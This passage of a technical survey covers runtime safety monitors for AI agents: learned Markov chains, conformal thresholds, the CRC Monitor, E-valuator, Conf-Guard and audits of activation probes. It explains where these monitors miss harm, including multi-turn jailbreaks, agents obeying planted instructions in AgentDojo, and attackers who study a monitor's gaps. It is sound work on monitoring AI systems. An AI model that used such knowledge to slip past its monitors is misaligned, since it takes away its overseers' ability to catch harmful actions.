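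A monitor can also include the uncertainty in its risk estimate. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) replaces each transition probability in a hidden Markov model with an interval, and its monitor reports the highest risk compatible with all the intervals. For the small chain, the monitor would report 49% instead of 31%. On a benchmark with two robots, one of which watches the other, the ordinary monitor understated the risk for almost half of the test sequences, while the interval monitor almost always overstated it. Most of the understatements were small, but they were large on another benchmark, built to contain dangerous regions that the system rarely visits, where the ordinary model had learned its probabilities from very few samples.

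### Results with household agents

Wang and Sun tested the monitor on simulated household tasks from the SafeAgentBench benchmark. The agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small and now old OpenAI model. The monitor intervened when the predicted probability of staying safe fell below a threshold, so a threshold of 0.9 means intervening at any predicted risk above 10%. It either halted the agent or re-prompted it, warning it and asking it to reconsider. The 2025 version also includes tests of AgentSpec, an earlier monitor by an overlapping team that checks each action against handwritten rules.

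For comparison, the last column of the table gives the calculated share of unsafe runs that would remain if someone cancelled runs at random, before they began, until the completion rate fell to the same level.

| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks | Unsafe runs with random cancelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% | – |
| AgentSpec | 19.79% | 59.38% | 40.6% |
| Re-prompt, threshold 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 32.7% |
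| Halt, threshold 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 33.5% |
| Halt, threshold 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 28.2% |
| Halt, threshold 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 13.9% |
| Halt, threshold 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 7.1% |

The monitor beats random cancelling at every threshold, so its probabilities contain information about which runs will go wrong. But much of the drop in unsafe runs from 40.63% to 2.60% comes from the agent hardly doing anything. Re-prompting is a far better use of the same prediction, since it removed about two thirds of the unsafe runs and kept four fifths of the completed tasks. AgentSpec is also strong, because its rules halved the unsafe runs without reducing completion. Per hundred runs, re-prompting led to 5.7 fewer unsafe runs than AgentSpec and 11.6 fewer completed tasks.

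The test was also fairly easy in that Wang and Sun built a separate chain for each task from 30 recordings of the agent attempting it. A household robot might repeat its chores often enough for this, but a coding agent gets a new request almost every time, and a chain learned on other requests may have quite different probabilities.

### Driving tests and what false alarms reveal about calibration

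The second set of tests used Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, in simulated traffic, and the chains predicted collisions and violations of traffic laws. Apollo is not a language model, so these results concern the prediction method more than monitoring AI agents. The 2025 version reports warning times for seven scenarios that ended in a violation, and the 2026 version also reports false alarms on safe runs.

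| Intervene when predicted risk exceeds | Safety threshold | Violations predicted (2025) | Warning time (2025) | False alarms on safe runs (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.3 | 1 of 7 scenarios | 0.35 s | 0% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 7 of 7 | 0.01 to 23 s | 75% |
| 30% | 0.7 | 7 of 7 | 0.8 to 39 s | 100% |

The longest warning reported in the abstract of the 2025 version, 38.66 seconds, occurred at a threshold where the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe run, so it doesn't show that the monitor can tell unsafe runs from safe ones. The two versions may not describe exactly the same chains, though. The 2026 version reports some different warning times, and it reports that warnings came before the violation in every case evaluated. Wang and Sun recommend a threshold of 0.3 because it produced no false alarms, but the safe runs came from only six scenarios. If each scenario counts as one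 independent trial, six without a false alarm are compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 39%.

The probabilities that the chains produce help explain the jump from 0% to 100%. For a left turn, Wang and Sun list a collision risk of 42% when the road ahead is clear and the car is moving, 47% when the road is clear and the car is almost stationary, and 57% when a road user with priority is ahead. All three are above 30%, one is above 50%, and none is above 70%. A chain with few states can produce only a few different probabilities, so a small change in the threshold can switch the alarm on or off for a large share of the driving time.

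Wang and Sun call these probabilities well calibrated, but they do not publish a reliability diagram, which plots predicted probabilities against observed frequencies. The false-alarm rates can't replace one. If a monitor correctly gives a run a 40% risk and the alarm limit is 30%, the alarm sounds, but the run still has a 60% chance of ending safely and counting as a false alarm. Calibration requires that, among runs whose predicted risk was above 30% at the first alarm, more than 30% go on to a violation. If the alarm sounds on every run, more than 30% of all runs must therefore end in a violation. This may well be true of scenarios designed to provoke violations, but it is certainly false of ordinary driving, so a chain learned from such scenarios would greatly overstate the danger on a normal trip.

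The household results allow a rough check of the predicted risks. At a threshold of 0.3, the monitor halted only runs with a predicted risk above 70%. Compared with no monitor, unsafe runs fell by 11.5 percentage points and completed tasks by 10.4. If each halted run would otherwise have become unsafe or completed its task, but not both, about 52% of them would have become unsafe, which suggests that the predictions were too high. This evidence is weak because a run can do both, and because the comparison is between different sets of runs. A proper test would measure calibration on new runs in which the monitor makes predictions but does not intervene.

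### How many runs a guarantee requires

Wang and Sun also provide a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee. For a true risk $r$ and an estimate $\hat r$, it has the form

$$\Pr\bigl(|\hat r-r|>\varepsilon\bigr)\le\delta$$

They chose $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$. This means that if they repeatedly recorded new runs and learned a new chain from them, at least 95% of the chains would estimate the risk to within 10 percentage points of its true value.

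The weaker version of the guarantee covers a single property chosen in advance, such as whether the agent ever reaches the unsafe state, and it uses the raw frequencies without smoothing. Wang and Sun calculate that it needs between 185 and 1,016 runs, figures they list for driving. The lower figure has a simple explanation. Suppose all recorded runs begin in the same state and continue to the end. The average number of visits to each state is then the same in the learned chain as in the recordings, and each visit leads to "unsafe" at the recorded rate. The chain's risk at the start of a run therefore equals the share of recorded runs that became unsafe. Estimating a share to within $\varepsilon$ is a standard problem, and a sufficient number of runs is

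$$n\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}=\frac{\ln 40}{0.02}\approx 185$$

So at the start of a run, the chain is no more informative than counting failures. It becomes useful later, when the monitor has to update its estimate based on the agent's current state. But less data is available for those updates. In the small chain, only one run in five enters "risky", so 185 runs would include about 37 that do.

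The experiments used 30 runs per task or scenario, for which the same formula guarantees an error of at most 25 percentage points. Wang and Sun acknowledge that they used fewer runs than required, but argue that the monitor worked well in practice. The household results support this claim when it comes to ranking runs. Even the full guarantee would help little with rare harms, since an estimate of 1% with a margin of 10 points can't distinguish a negligible risk from a serious one. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take about 18,400 runs.

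The stronger version of the guarantee covers a whole family of properties at once. The number of visits it requires to every state grows with the square of a conditioning number, which measures how much a small error in the transition probabilities can be amplified in the final probability. For household tasks, the conditioning number was between 1 and 481, and the guarantee needed between 530 and about 100,000 runs.

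In the driving chains, the conditioning number was between 10 million and 100 million, which is too large for the stronger guarantee to be achievable. It is this large because the car stays in the same state with a probability above 99.9% at each step. Suppose that at every step a car has a 1 in 10,000 chance of colliding, a 1 in 10,000 chance of arriving, and otherwise drives on. Its risk of colliding before it arrives is 50%. If the collision chance estimated from the recordings is 1 in 20,000 instead, the calculated risk falls to 33%, so an error of 0.005 percentage points in one transition probability changes the result by 17 percentage points.

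Smoothing makes this worse. If a transition has a true probability of 1 in 100,000 and the recordings contain 10,000 steps from its starting state, the transition probably never appears in them. Adding 1 to its count gives it a probability of about 1 in 10,000, ten times too high. Wang and Sun therefore used raw frequencies for driving. But if no recorded run ended in a collision, the chain's estimate of collision risk will be exactly zero.

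### History that the predicates leave out

All of these guarantees assume that the real system is a Markov chain on the chosen states. Wang and Sun name this assumption as a main threat to their results and note that the PAC bounds don't cover errors from badly chosen predicates.

Suppose an office agent reads one file and then writes an email. In half of the runs the file is private, and 58% of those emails leak something. In the other half the file is public, and 2% of the emails leak something. The predicates record which kind of file the agent is reading and whether it is writing an email, but once it is writing, they no longer record what it has read. All runs pass through the same state, "writing an email", from which 30% become unsafe. The chain therefore gives a 30% risk at every point:

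| Point in the run | Chain's estimate | True risk |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 30% |
| Reading a private file | 30% | 58% |
| Reading a public file | 30% | 2% |
| Writing, after a private file | 30% | 58% |
| Writing, after a public file | 30% | 2% |

A million more runs would bring the estimate closer to 30%, which is correct only at the start of a run. With a limit of 50%, the monitor would never intervene, and with a limit of 25%, it would stop every run before the agent opened a file. The predicted share of unsafe runs would still match the actual share, as it does for a monitor that always reports the base rate.

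A more specific test can find the problem. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* compares the learned chain with one in which the next state depends on the last two states, and rejects the simpler chain if the longer memory improves the fit enough to justify its extra parameters. In a simulation with 15 sets of runs that had such a memory, this test rejected the simpler chain for all 15, while a check on how long successful runs took, which is closer to comparing overall results, rejected it for none. The test would work in the office example because the state before "writing an email" reveals the type of file. If no predicate recorded the type of file, no test on the states could recover it.

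Adding a predicate such as "has read a private file" solves this problem by splitting "writing an email" into two states, with risks of 58% and 2%. Wang and Sun did something similar for driving, where one predicate records whether the car broke a given law during the past 100 time frames. It is hard to know which parts of the history matter. Their system can derive predicates automatically from the definition of the unsafe state, but the facts that define a violation are not always the ones that predict it. Each additional predicate also doubles the number of possible states, so twelve predicates allow 4,096 states, while 30 runs of 20 steps contain only 600 transitions.

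Intervals around the probabilities don't solve this problem either. Skurka and colleagues proved that their learned models converge to the true risk if the models have the same states as the real system. They also tested "coarse" models that left out some of the system's variables. With a coarse model of a snakes-and-ladders game, even the interval monitor, which was designed to be cautious, understated the risk for a significant number of sequences.

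## The CRC Monitor: conformal limits on a monitor's error rate

The guarantees for a learned Markov chain assume that the chain has the right states. Conformal prediction needs only a risk score, no matter how badly calibrated, and held-out cases for setting the threshold, so it works without a model of the agent. Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators developed it from the late 1990s on. The most common version, split conformal prediction, sets the threshold on different cases from those used to train the scoring model.

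### Ranking a new case among safe ones

Suppose a developer wants a command monitor to flag at most 1% of safe commands. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give a recipe that needs only safe cases:

1. Collect $n$ safe commands that played no part in training the monitor.
2. Score each of them, with higher scores for more suspicious commands.
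3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and use the $k$th as the threshold, where $k=\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$. Here $\alpha$ is the target false-alarm rate, and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Flag a new command if its score is above the threshold.

With 99 safe commands and a target of 1%, $k=100\times0.99=99$, so the threshold is the highest of the 99 scores, say 0.83.

To see why this works, put a new safe command together with the other 99. If all 100 are exchangeable, each is equally likely to have the highest score. The monitor flags the new command only if it outscores all the others, which happens with probability 1/100. In general, the monitor flags a new safe command only if it ranks among the top $n+1-k$ of the $n+1$ commands, so

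$$\Pr(\text{flag}\mid\text{safe})\le\frac{n+1-k}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

Ties between scores can only make flags rarer. The argument depends only on the order of the scores, so it holds whether commands scored 0.83 are harmful 83% of the time or almost never.

The same ranking argument can produce prediction sets. For example, it can give an image classifier a set of labels that contains the right one with at least 90% probability. A monitor could similarly report "safe", "unsafe" or both, and escalate the cases where it can't rule out either.

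### One calibration set or many

The 1% is an average over all the sets of 99 safe commands that the developer might have collected. The developer has only one set, and its highest score may be unusually low. If the scores have no ties, the long-run false-alarm rate of the resulting threshold follows a Beta(1, 99) distribution. Its mean is 1%, but the rate has a 37% chance of being above 1% and a 5% chance of being above 3%. With 999 safe commands, the rate would usually be between about 0.5% and 1.7%.

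In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) consider a company that buys one expensive calibration set and relies on it for many decisions. A guarantee that holds only on average across other companies' calibration sets is of little use to it. They therefore propose the stronger guarantee, which holds for all but a small fraction of calibration sets.

With 299 safe commands for calibration, the ordinary recipe sets the threshold at the third-highest score. To be 95% sure that the false-alarm rate is at most 1%, the developer has to use the highest score instead. With fewer than 299 commands, even the highest score would not be enough. The higher threshold lowers the average false-alarm rate to 0.33%, but it also makes the monitor miss more harmful commands. Neither guarantee holds if later traffic differs from the calibration data, a problem that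 Gao examined in activation monitors.

### What an average leaves open

Even a monitor with a false-alarm rate of exactly 1% may treat some users much worse than others. If a tenth of the safe sessions come from one group, the monitor could flag 10% of that group's safe sessions and none of the others. The simple detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested had a similar gap in false-alarm rates between ordinary sessions and harmless ones that resemble attacks. A developer can calibrate a separate threshold for each group that the monitor can recognise. But as Angelopoulos and Bates point out, a guarantee for every individual input is impossible in general.

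The guarantee also runs in the wrong direction for a reviewer, who wants to know how likely a flagged case is to be harmful. A monitor can report a new case's rank as a conformal p-value:

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of safe calibration cases with an equal or higher score}}{n+1}$$

A command that outscores all 99 safe ones gets a p-value of 1%. This means at most 1% of safe commands look this suspicious. It does not mean the command has a 99% probability of being harmful. That probability also depends on the base rate and on how often harmful commands score this high.

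In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) used language models to screen emails for phishing. With Claude Sonnet 4, conformal calibration reduced the false-alarm rate from 4.0% to 0.8% and the share of phishing emails caught from 93.8% to 87.5%. If 2% of emails are phishing, these rates imply that calibration raises the share of flags that are correct from 32% to 69%. If only 0.1% are phishing, just 10% of the calibrated monitor's flags are correct, although its false-alarm rate is still 0.8%.

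The calibration uses only legitimate emails, so it does not guarantee how much phishing the monitor catches. The limit on false alarms would hold even if the scores were random, but a flag would then leave the probability of harm unchanged.

### Conformal risk control

Some errors are a matter of degree. A monitor might highlight most of the dangerous passages in a long document but miss a few. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends conformal prediction to any bounded loss that never rises as the system becomes more cautious, such as the share of dangerous passages missed.

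Write $L_i(\lambda)$ for the loss on calibration case $i$ when the setting is $\lambda$, with higher settings being more cautious, and $B$ for the largest possible loss. The method chooses the least cautious setting that satisfies

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_i(\lambda)+B\right)\le\alpha$$

This amounts to assuming that the new case will have the worst possible loss. The resulting setting $\hat\lambda$ has the guarantee

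$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[L_{n+1}(\hat\lambda)\bigr]\le\alpha$$

As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) makes explicit, the expectation covers both the draw of the calibration data and the new case.

The proof compares $\hat\lambda$ with $\lambda'$, the setting we would choose if we knew the new case's loss. All $n+1$ cases play the same role in choosing $\lambda'$, so by exchangeability the expected loss on the new case at $\lambda'$ is their expected average loss, which is at most $\alpha$. We choose $\hat\lambda$ by assuming the largest possible loss on the new case, so it is at least as cautious as $\lambda'$ and its loss can't be higher.

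If the loss is 1 for a false alarm and 0 otherwise, and caution means fewer flags, the method reduces to the earlier recipe. With 99 safe commands and a target of 1%, the losses must sum to zero, so the threshold is again the highest score. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested a loss with intermediate values, the share of tumour pixels missed by a model that marks tumours in medical images. They limited the average share to 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, with 1,000 images for calibration, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points between splits.

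The requirement that the loss move in only one direction rules out a natural choice for monitors, the total loss from false alarms and missed harm, because raising an alarm threshold lowers the loss on safe cases but raises it on harmful ones. For losses that can move in either direction, Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that the method can exceed its limit by almost any amount. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the proof depends on stability, which roughly means that no single case has much influence on the outcome. Methods whose loss moves in one direction are automatically stable, but other methods can be stable too.

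### Many checks, one alarm

In July 2026, Schirmer and colleagues applied conformal risk control to responses as a language model writes them. Their CRC Monitor uses a verifier, a model that estimates how likely the text so far is to be safe. The verifier gives a score $s_t$ after each step, which can be a token, a reasoning step or a whole reply in a conversation. The monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold $\lambda$.

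Repeated checks create a problem for any fixed threshold. If each check had a 1% chance of a false alarm and the checks were independent, 50 checks would raise a false alarm on 39% of safe responses. The CRC Monitor avoids this by treating the whole response as one case. An alarm occurs at some point exactly when the lowest score in the response is below $\lambda$, so calibration needs only the lowest score from each safe response. With 99 safe responses and a 1% target, the threshold is the lowest of those 99 lowest scores. The guarantee then covers all the checks together:

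$$\Pr\Bigl(\min_t s_t<\hat\lambda\;\Big|\;\text{safe}\Bigr)\le\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the target rate. The scores within a response can depend on each other in any way, because only whole responses have to be exchangeable.

A second version, called UCB for "upper confidence bound", offers the stronger guarantee that holds for most calibration sets. Either version can limit missed detections instead, if the developer calibrates it on unsafe responses, but it then places no limit on the false-alarm rate. When Schirmer and colleagues limited missed detections on mathematics problems, strict limits led to high false-alarm rates.

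### Results of the CRC Monitor

The three datasets in the experiments define "unsafe" in different ways.

| Dataset | Unsafe means | Verifier | Unsafe cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | A wrong answer to a mathematics problem | A model trained to judge steps of reasoning | Over 90% at a target of about 30% (Mistral 7B's answers) |
| FineHarm | A harmful response to a single prompt | A small model trained on FineHarm itself | Nearly all |
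| Anthropic Red Teaming | A conversation in which an attack succeeded | The original Llama Guard | Under 80% |

Both versions kept the false-alarm rate within its target on all three datasets. On MATH, they raised correct alarms about halfway through the answer on average.

The detection rates depended mostly on the verifier. Schirmer and colleagues also tried a signal that takes almost no extra computation, the probabilities that the language model gave to the tokens it wrote. At a target of about 30%, they caught around half of Mistral's wrong answers with this signal and over 90% with the separate verifier.

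The false-alarm targets in that comparison ranged from 5% to 50%, which is far too high for ordinary traffic, where harm is so rare that nearly all alarms would be false. The "safe" conversations in the Red Teaming data are attacks that failed, so a threshold calibrated on them limits false alarms among failed attacks. The false-alarm rate could be quite different for people asking about recipes or tax forms.

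### E-valuator and accumulated evidence

The CRC Monitor looks only at the single worst score. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, instead combine all the scores so far. Their method compares how likely the scores are in a run that will fail with how likely they are in a run that will succeed:

$$M_t=\frac{p(s_1,\dots,s_t\mid\text{failure})}{p(s_1,\dots,s_t\mid\text{success})}$$

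In successful runs, the expected value of this ratio is 1 at every step. A theorem by Jean Ville implies that the probability that the ratio ever reaches $1/\alpha$ in such a run is at most $\alpha$. To keep the false-alarm rate at or below 5%, the monitor can raise an alarm when the ratio reaches 20, no matter how often it checks.

The two probabilities are unknown in practice, so E-valuator (Sadhuka et al.) estimates their ratio by training a small classifier for each step. Errors in the estimate can break Ville's guarantee, so E-valuator also calibrates the threshold on the highest ratio reached in each successful held-out run. The CRC Monitor uses its lowest score in the same way. E-valuator's calibration gives a guarantee that holds for most calibration sets.

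They tested the method on agents answering questions and solving mathematics problems, so a "failure" is again a wrong answer. The table shows the results on HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, with a false-alarm limit of 40%.

| Method | False alarms | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's score taken as a probability | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio with a version of Ville's threshold | 41% | 84% |
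| One calibrated threshold on the verifier's score | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

The third method is close to the UCB version of the CRC Monitor, and here it did much worse than e-valuator. It also took 4.3 steps on average to stop a failing run, compared with 3.2 for e-valuator. On MATH, however, Schirmer and colleagues found that UCB and the calibrated e-valuator caught about the same number of wrong answers, and that UCB caught them earlier.

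The quality of the verifiers may explain much of this disagreement. Combining several scores should help most when each one is unreliable. Schirmer and colleagues' results fit this, since e-valuator caught the most cases on Red Teaming, where the verifier was weak, and the single threshold caught the most on FineHarm, where the verifier was strong. On HotpotQA, the verifier was a language model that wrote its probability as text. Such scores often take only a few distinct values, which would explain why the single threshold's false alarm rate was only 12% when the limit was 40%.

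Schirmer and colleagues averaged each monitor's delay only over the unsafe cases it caught, so the comparison of speed can mislead. A monitor that catches the same cases as another at the same times, plus some difficult ones near the end, counts as slower.

Sadhuka and colleagues also give an example in which a perfectly calibrated score produces a false-alarm rate of about 50%. Suppose 99% of runs have a 0.5% chance of success and the other 1% have a 50% chance, and the verifier reports these chances correctly. Someone who wants few false alarms stops only the runs with a chance of success below 1%. Out of 100,000 runs, 995 would have succeeded, and this rule stops 495 of them.

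### Conf-Guard and attacks over several turns

Some jailbreaks spread a harmful request over several turns of a conversation, each of which may look harmless. In *Conf-Guard*, Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) built a monitor for such attacks that limits misses rather than false alarms. It scores the conversation after every turn and ends it when the score crosses a threshold. They calibrated the threshold on malicious conversations, each labelled with the turn by which the monitor should have ended it. With a target of 90%, the monitor stops at least 90% of attacks by the labelled turn, on average over calibration sets and attacks.

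The guarantee requires whole conversations to be exchangeable, so it can still hold if attackers change their approach from turn to turn. But new attackers have to resemble those in the calibration data, and someone who has studied the monitor and knows what it misses is not a random draw from that group. The guarantee sometimes failed even without such an attacker, when Zhang and colleagues tested the monitor on kinds of attack missing from the calibration data.

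Conf-Guard can compute its score by combining an existing guard model's output with a measure of how unusual a turn is compared with harmless ones. It can also calibrate a separate threshold for each signal and stop the conversation as soon as either is crossed. This keeps the guarantee on misses without any correction, because extra alarms can only reduce misses. A monitor that limits false alarms would need a correction, because two signals with false-alarm rates of 1% each could together reach 2%.

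Zhang and colleagues tested 78 combinations of datasets, guard models and settings and found no violations of the guarantee when calibration and test data were alike. To measure how good the scores were, they set the thresholds so that the monitor stopped 5% of harmless conversations. The table shows the share of attacks that still succeeded against chatbots the team had deliberately made easy to attack.

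| Attackers | Best guard model alone | Conf-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.8% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.0% | 12.5% |
| Human testers | 56.2% | 47.2% |

Against automated attackers, Conf-Guard did only slightly better than the best guard model. The gain was larger against human testers, but the margin of error is about ten percentage points, and nearly half of the attacks still succeeded. Because the guarantee fixes the share of attacks stopped, a monitor with a weak score has to stop more harmless conversations to meet it. With WildGuard as the underlying guard model, 19% of the human attacks got through even when the monitor stopped 15% of harmless conversations, so a developer who wanted to guarantee stopping 90% of such attacks would have to stop more than 15% of harmless conversations.

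Any conformal guarantee also takes its labels as given. In the automated conversations, the attacking and responding models labelled their own turns, and Zhang and colleagues validated the conversations by hand. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) relies much more heavily on a guard model. It derives an upper bound on the risk of a chatbot's answers, but defines that risk as one minus the guard's probability of "safe". If the guard confidently rates a harmful answer as safe, as Llama Guard 3 did with many of the unsafe responses in BeaverTails, that answer lowers the certified risk.

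## An audit of activation monitors: thresholds that fail on new data

Conformal thresholds depend on new cases resembling the calibration cases, which nobody can verify in advance. Gao tested these thresholds on activation probes, which use little enough compute to run on all traffic and often serve as a first filter. To pass the audit, a probe needed enough safe cases to set a threshold, harmful cases that scored above it, and a false-alarm rate that stayed within its limit on new data. No probe passed all three tests on any of the four datasets, although Gao chose the pass mark for detection, 80% of harmful cases.

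Only one of the datasets, AgentDojo, concerns attacks. In it, an agent reads a tool result that contains a planted instruction, and the probe predicts whether the agent will carry it out. On the other datasets, the probes predict whether a user's request is high-stakes, whether a chatbot will refuse a request, or whether a web agent will fail its task. Here, "harmful" means whatever the probe has to detect.

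### Why 59 safe cases are the minimum

Gao uses the stronger kind of guarantee, which has to hold for 95% of the calibration sets that a developer might have collected. Suppose the limit on false alarms is 5% and the developer has $m$ independent safe cases. The highest threshold these cases can support is the highest of their scores. This threshold is too low if more than 5% of all safe cases score above it, which happens only if all $m$ calibration cases come from the lower-scoring 95%. The probability of that is $0.95^m$, and it has to be at most 5%:

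$$0.95^m\le0.05\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad m\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95}\approx58.4$$

So the developer needs at least 59 safe cases. For a limit of 10%, the same calculation with 0.9 in place of 0.95 gives 28.4, which rounds up to 29 cases.

The web-agent dataset, ST-WebAgentBench, had only 23 cases. With that few, Gao's procedure can't certify a false-alarm limit below about 12%, so it set no threshold and the probe never raised an alarm. Gao rightly doesn't count the resulting lack of false alarms as a success. The weaker guarantee, which holds only on average, needs 19 cases for a 5% limit. A developer could have used it here, at the risk that an unlucky set of cases would lead to a false-alarm rate above 5%.

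A developer with barely enough cases must also set the threshold higher than necessary. With 69 safe cases, the only threshold that meets the 5% limit is the highest score, and on average about 1.4% of new safe cases will exceed it. With 372 cases, the developer can use the twelfth-highest score, which about 3.2% will exceed on average.

### Many steps from a few tasks

The large amount of data that agents produce may not make up for a shortage of safe cases, because steps from the same task tend to resemble each other. The test runs in ST-WebAgentBench contained 2,237 steps, but the safe runs came from only 28 task templates.

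Suppose a probe raises false alarms throughout 5% of safe tasks, perhaps because those tasks involve passwords, and none in the rest. A developer records ten safe tasks of 100 steps each. There is a 60% chance that none of the ten is a task that triggers false alarms, so that all 1,000 steps pass without one. If the developer treated the steps as independent, they would then certify a false-alarm rate of at most 0.3%, although the true rate is 5%. Ten tasks without an alarm only justify an upper bound of about 26%. To certify a lower bound, the developer would need to record more tasks; recording longer ones would not help.

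Gao therefore counts whole tasks or requests and uses the highest score from each, much as the CRC Monitor uses the lowest safety score from each response.

### Good rankings, few detections

The table shows the main probe's results on each dataset, with false alarms and detections measured on test data.

| The probe predicts | Safe calibration cases | AUROC | 5% limit: false alarms, harmful cases caught | 10% limit: false alarms, harmful cases caught |
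|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 69 | 0.945 | 1.0%, 50.0% | 2.0%, 64.6% |
| Refusals | 372 | 0.934 | 1.8%, 71.9% | 8.7%, 77.8% |
| Obeying a planted instruction (AgentDojo) | 100 | 0.803 | 0%, 5.3% | 18.7%, 52.6% |
| Failed web tasks (ST-WebAgentBench) | 23 | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold |

On the first two datasets, the probes stayed within their false-alarm limits but missed between a fifth and a half of the harmful cases. They were still useful, because adding activations to a monitor that reads only the text raised the share of high-stakes requests caught at the 5% false-alarm limit from 38% to 64%. For refusals, the share rose from 61% to 72%.

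On AgentDojo, the probe and the text-only monitor each caught 2 of 38 harmful cases at the 5% limit. The two combined caught one. With so few cases, the true detection rate of either monitor alone could be as high as 18%, which would still be poor.

A probe with a higher AUROC can be a worse alarm. In an exploratory test on refusals, Gao trained a probe to rank cases well only at false-alarm rates up to 10%. Its AUROC was 0.918, compared with 0.934 for the original probe, but at the 10% limit it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78% and raised fewer false alarms. A version trained for the 5% limit did much worse than the original, so the method is not yet reliable.

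### AgentDojo: twice the certified rate

For the 10% limit on AgentDojo, Gao set the threshold at the fifth-highest of 100 safe scores. The guarantee put the false-alarm rate below 8.92%, with 95% confidence. On the test data, the probe flagged 14 of 75 safe cases, or 18.67%.

If calibration and test cases were alike, we would expect about 4 false alarms rather than 14. When the 100 calibration scores and 75 test scores are sorted together, at least 14 test cases score above the fifth-highest calibration score only if at most 4 of the top 18 scores come from calibration cases, which make up 57% of the total. In a random ordering, this happens 0.17% of the time. The audit covered six such thresholds for its main probes, and allowing for all six raises the probability to about 1%.

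Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation if the cases are independent, but they may not be fully independent. AgentDojo creates its cases by pairing ordinary user tasks with planted instructions, so several cases share a user task. Gao put different user tasks in the calibration and test sets, so a few tasks with unusually high scores could have produced many of the 14 alarms. Chance would then be more plausible than calculated. Even so, a developer could not rely on the threshold, because it would depend on which tasks happened to be in the calibration set.

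The false alarm rate also depends on how many attempts are counted per case. The agent attempted each case ten times, and a case counted as a false alarm if the monitor flagged even one safe attempt. When Gao counted only the first attempt and recalibrated, the monitor that combines text and activations flagged 11.8% of 34 safe cases, compared with 20% when counting all ten attempts.

The false alarms were also unevenly spread. At the 5% limit, the text-only monitor flagged 2.7% of all safe cases, but 14.3% of those in the part of AgentDojo that simulates the Slack messaging service.

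More calibration data can make a threshold much more stable as long as the traffic stays similar. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) calibrated a probe for hacking requests on 3,846 benign conversations. The threshold was meant to flag 5% of such conversations, and it flagged 5.44% of those in the test set but only 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions from another source. A stricter threshold, meant to flag 1%, flagged 2% of the harmless cybersecurity questions in a third dataset. The shift to coding sessions adds no false alarms, but the threshold is higher than that traffic requires, so the probe may miss misuse it could have caught.

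Traffic also changes when a developer replaces the model. The UK AI Security Institute found that newer models are harder to monitor (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026), so data from an older model may not represent its successor.

### Correcting the threshold after each error

If the traffic keeps changing, the threshold can change with it. Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, starts with an ordinary conformal threshold and adjusts it after every case. With a 5% target, each error makes the method more cautious by 19 times as much as each correct result makes it less cautious, so the adjustments balance when 5% of the results are errors. However, someone has to supply the correct label after every prediction, which is unrealistic for a monitor that checks millions of commands.

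Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, apply the same idea directly to decisions. Suppose a coding agent runs every command with a risk score below $\lambda$ and asks a human about the rest. The loss $\ell_t$ is 1 if the agent runs a harmful command at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. After each step, the controller updates the threshold:

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta\,(\varepsilon-\ell_t)$$

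Here $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable average loss and $\eta$ is the step size. With $\varepsilon=1\%$ and $\eta=0.05$, running a harmful command lowers $\lambda$ by 0.0495, and every other step raises it by 0.0005.

The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After $t$ steps,

$$\text{average loss}=\varepsilon+\frac{\lambda_1-\lambda_{t+1}}{\eta\,t}$$

The average loss can stay well above $\varepsilon$ only if $\lambda$ keeps falling. But once $\lambda$ reaches 0, the agent asks the human about every command, and the losses stop as long as the human makes no mistakes. So $\lambda$ can't fall below $-0.05$. If it starts at 0.5, the average loss is at most $1\%+11/t$, which is 2.1% after 1,000 commands and 1.1% after 10,000.

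This argument involves no probabilities, so it holds even if an attacker chooses every command. It does require a safe setting, but Lekeufack and colleagues allow that setting to take several steps to work, since a robot can't always stop at once.

The guarantee covers only the average, though. After 10,000 harmless commands, $\lambda$ would have risen from 0.5 to 5.5, far above any possible score. The agent could then run about 90 harmful commands in a row before $\lambda$ fell back to 1, and the average would still be below 1%. Capping $\lambda$ at 1 prevents this without weakening the bound, but the controller still becomes stricter only after harm has occurred.

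Lekeufack and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to cross a plaza full of pedestrians recorded on video. The controller adjusted how strongly the robot avoided people, to keep an average distance of at least two metres.

| Method | Time to cross | Collision |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring pedestrians | 8.6 s | Yes |
| Adaptive conformal inference, 3 step sizes | 25 to 27 s | Yes, at all 3 |
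| Conformal Decision Theory, 3 larger step sizes | 16 to 17 s | No |
| Conformal Decision Theory, smallest step size | 20 s | Yes |
| Always maximally cautious | Never arrived | No |

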